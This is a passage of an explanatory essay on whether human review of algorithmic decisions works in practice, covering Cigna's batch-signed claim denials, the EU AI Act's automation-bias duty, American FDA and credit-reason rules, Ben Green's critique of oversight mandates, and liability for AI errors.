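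A reviewer who comes in after the decision has an easier job in some ways. They see far fewer cases, only those that someone thinks are wrong, and they have the client's account of why. But they can't catch an error that nobody contests. Borrowers rarely complain about a loan they should not have received, and many people who are wrongly refused will give up.

### Doctors who signed in batches

The best-known report of professionals signing without reviewing is *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a joint investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. It describes PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to check whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which the company considered the test or procedure justified. If it wasn't, the claim went to a Cigna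 doctor, who could sign a batch of denials without opening any patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That adds up to about 100 hours for all 300,000 claims. A doctor might have signed most of a batch at once and studied a few claims, but the doctors can't have studied many. Spending two minutes on each of just 1% of the claims would have used up the entire 100 hours.

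Cigna disputed the report. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and helped it pay doctors faster for common, relatively inexpensive tests. It also said the review took place after treatment and so didn't prevent anyone from receiving care. These are fair points about how much harm the system could do, although a patient can still end up with the bill. Matching codes might even have produced mostly correct denials, but Cigna's doctors could hardly have known, because they were not looking at the patients' records.

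Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They argue that the company promised them a doctor's judgement on whether their care was medically necessary but gave them an algorithm's. In March 2025 the judge narrowed the case but let it proceed. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling didn't settle how Cigna's doctors had worked.

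The right to appeal was a weak substitute for review. According to the ProPublica report, Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal these denials. If 10,000 of the denials were wrong and patients appealed those at the same rate, appeals would correct at most 500 and leave at least 9,500 in place.

#### Telling review from a signature

Time per case is useful evidence because it limits what a reviewer could have done, but a long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer examined the case. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a loan officer who keeps an application open for ten minutes may be doing something else. The bank or insurer also has to ask whether the reviewer could see anything beyond the recommendation, whether they knew enough to judge it, and what happened to them if they disagreed. An officer who needs a manager's permission to override the AI, but not to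 approve its advice, has less authority than their job title suggests.

The most direct test is to measure how many errors the review catches. An insurer could add 100 denials it knows to be wrong to the doctors' queue over several months and count how many they stop. If the doctors sign all 100, their review adds nothing, whatever the procedure manual requires. Stopping 60 would be evidence of a real check, though the insurer would still need to know how many sound denials they reversed. No court in the SCHUFA cases asked for such figures, which would be better evidence than a policy document or a low rate of agreement with the software.

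Such a test would have to be repeated, because someone who reads every file at first can gradually start signing without reading after months of correct recommendations. Hospital staff with alert fatigue similarly start to ignore alerts.

### The AI Act's duty to stay aware

The EU's AI Act is meant to address this problem before a system reaches the professional. The relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness and many AI-based medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as the bank or hospital that uses it, to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

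Article 14 also requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to "remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They found little in the Act's legislative history to explain why it mentions only this bias and not others, such as algorithm aversion.

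They also think the duty falls on the wrong company, or at least should not fall on that company alone. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the bank or hospital controls the workload, the training, the deadlines and the consequences of an override, all of which can contribute to automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent people, but the specific duty concerning automation bias falls on providers. A software company could therefore supply a well-designed warning to a hospital that gives its radiologists too little time to act on it.

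Awareness of automation bias may do little to reduce it. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered the physicians' scores despite their AI training. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty to raise awareness as mere notification, and just add a paragraph to the manual or a message on the screen. They would prefer to read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias, and want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on it.

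Measures that reduce automation bias can also make people reject good advice. A provider worried about compliance might display doubts about every recommendation, which would harm the deployer and clients whose correct recommendations the staff overrode. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that one could read the Act as a choice to tolerate some human error to keep people in charge. That position is coherent, but a patient might still prefer the version of the system that leads to fewer wrong diagnoses.

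Enforcement will be difficult because a regulator can almost never prove automation bias from a single decision. It would need records of many decisions and a reliable way to tell which were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that there may be no way to establish the right answer for many decisions, which would include most loan refusals.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in amendments that entered into force in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

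### Two American rules

In American law, the clinician's ability to check advice helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device, so its developer doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software when making a decision about a patient.

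Mammography software does not meet the first of these conditions, so it remains a device. A program that reads a patient's laboratory results and recommends a drug could meet both if it shows which results and which treatment guideline it used. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA generally treated software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options as a device. In January 2026, the FDA said it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This makes the clinician's opportunity to review the basis for a recommendation more important.

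However, the condition requires the developer to show only that a clinician could check the advice. It doesn't require evidence of how many clinicians do so or how many errors they find. As with explanations, the condition helps most where checking the advice is much quicker than solving the case from scratch.

The main American rule for lenders comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell them that they can request those reasons. Writing that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. If the lender combines a score with an officer's judgement, the reasons must come from whichever part led to the refusal. An officer who turns down an applicant with a passing score must therefore be able to name a reason of their own.

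This duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, which is its main practical advantage over Article 22. A lender can't avoid it by adding an officer's signature, and the applicant doesn't have to prove that the officer ignored the file. A list of reasons can readily expose some errors, such as a refusal for "delinquent debts" that belong to another person with the same name. It is much less useful against discrimination, because the applicant can't see how the lender treated others with the same debts. Loan professionals also did little to stop discrimination in the European Commission's experiment. The duty doesn't entitle the applicant to have a person reconsider the decision.

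### Green's case against oversight rules

The most sustained criticism of laws that rely on human review is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight. Green begins with the evidence that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect. They follow wrong advice, override good advice and add their own biases.

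Green argues that oversight rules are worse than useless because they make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency that could not defend letting an unreliable algorithm decide alone can defend using it once an official approves its output. The rule gives the agency and the public a false sense of security, and nobody has to settle whether the algorithm should have been used at all.

The sign-off also lets the agency and the vendor blame the official who had the final say when the system harms someone. That person usually had no part in choosing the system, could not change it and may have had little time to question it. A Cigna doctor could have refused to sign a batch, but the company drew up the list of acceptable diagnoses and set up the process around it.

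Green wants institutions to be responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision in question, and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public or its representatives could then review the justification and reject it.

Green's first step claims more than the evidence supports, at least in lending. The suppliers who received a slider in Costello and colleagues' experiment saw fewer late payments, and the evaluators who saw an AI's reasons corrected some of its mistakes. People can improve on the software when they have information it lacks. But Green's remedy doesn't depend on people always failing, because it would have institutions find out whether a professional helps in their setting before they rely on one. Few of the lenders and hospitals in this field have done that.

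#### What a human adviser adds in the client's eyes

A field experiment at a large European savings bank is relevant to Green's worry about false security. In *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues gave customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker, who had the final say. The banker's involvement didn't reduce the quality of the advice. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when the banker took part, particularly for riskier investments.

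In a further online experiment, Yang and colleagues found that a human presence made customers more willing to trust the joint advice mainly by making it more appealing. Their greater willingness did not come from a belief that the person and the AI together produced better advice.

In this experiment the customers benefited, because the advice was good and more of them followed it. A hospital might want the same effect if patients are refusing sound treatment because a computer suggested it. But customers would presumably also have found poor recommendations more appealing if the banker had signed them without reading them. So regulators have as much reason to ask what advisers do as banks have to keep them. The result applies less directly to lending decisions, since a refused applicant has no advice to accept or reject, though a human signature might still make them less inclined to appeal.

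### Who should answer for the error

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) defend human oversight on grounds that don't depend entirely on how often reviewers catch the AI's errors. They accept that reviewers may rely on the AI too much, lack the time to judge its output or know too little to challenge it. They argue that a person is still needed because an AI system has no legal personality. It can't compensate anyone, and the prospect of having to pay doesn't make it more careful. A named professional can be held responsible, and can also consider circumstances that a fixed rule would ignore.

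A borrower who wants to explain a missed payment needs a person to explain it to, even if that person would be poor at reviewing other files. This supports a right to human intervention on request, as in Article 22 of the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, more than it supports requiring a signature on every decision.

Blaming someone prevents future errors only if that person could have acted differently. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist 30 seconds per scan, and the software misses a cancer that most radiologists would need two minutes to find. Holding the radiologist liable compensates the patient if there is insurance, but the next radiologist will still have only 30 seconds. The hospital could change the schedule and the vendor could improve the software, but they have little reason to if neither pays for the error.

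Liability can also change which way the professional errs. A clinician who wrongly overrides the AI leaves a record of rejecting correct advice, whereas one who follows wrong advice can say that the system was approved and everyone used it. If clinicians expect courts to see it this way, agreeing with the AI is safer for them. A loan officer whom the bank blames for every default has the opposite incentive and will refuse sound applicants whom the AI would have approved. Making professionals accountable therefore works only if their employer counts both kinds of mistake.

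Lawmakers can hold both the professional and the companies behind them responsible. The AI Act already divides its duties between providers and deployers, although Corrêa and colleagues note that it doesn't directly regulate who is liable for harm. They also criticise its lack of provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier want both providers and deployers to answer for automation bias. A hospital could then be at fault for giving clinicians an impossible workload, and a vendor for an interface that takes one click to agree with a recommendation and ten to disagree.

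A European product liability directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective diagnostic system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. A doctor's failure to notice the defect doesn't release the manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and damage to property but not purely financial loss, so it excludes most of what a person loses when a bank wrongly refuses them a loan.
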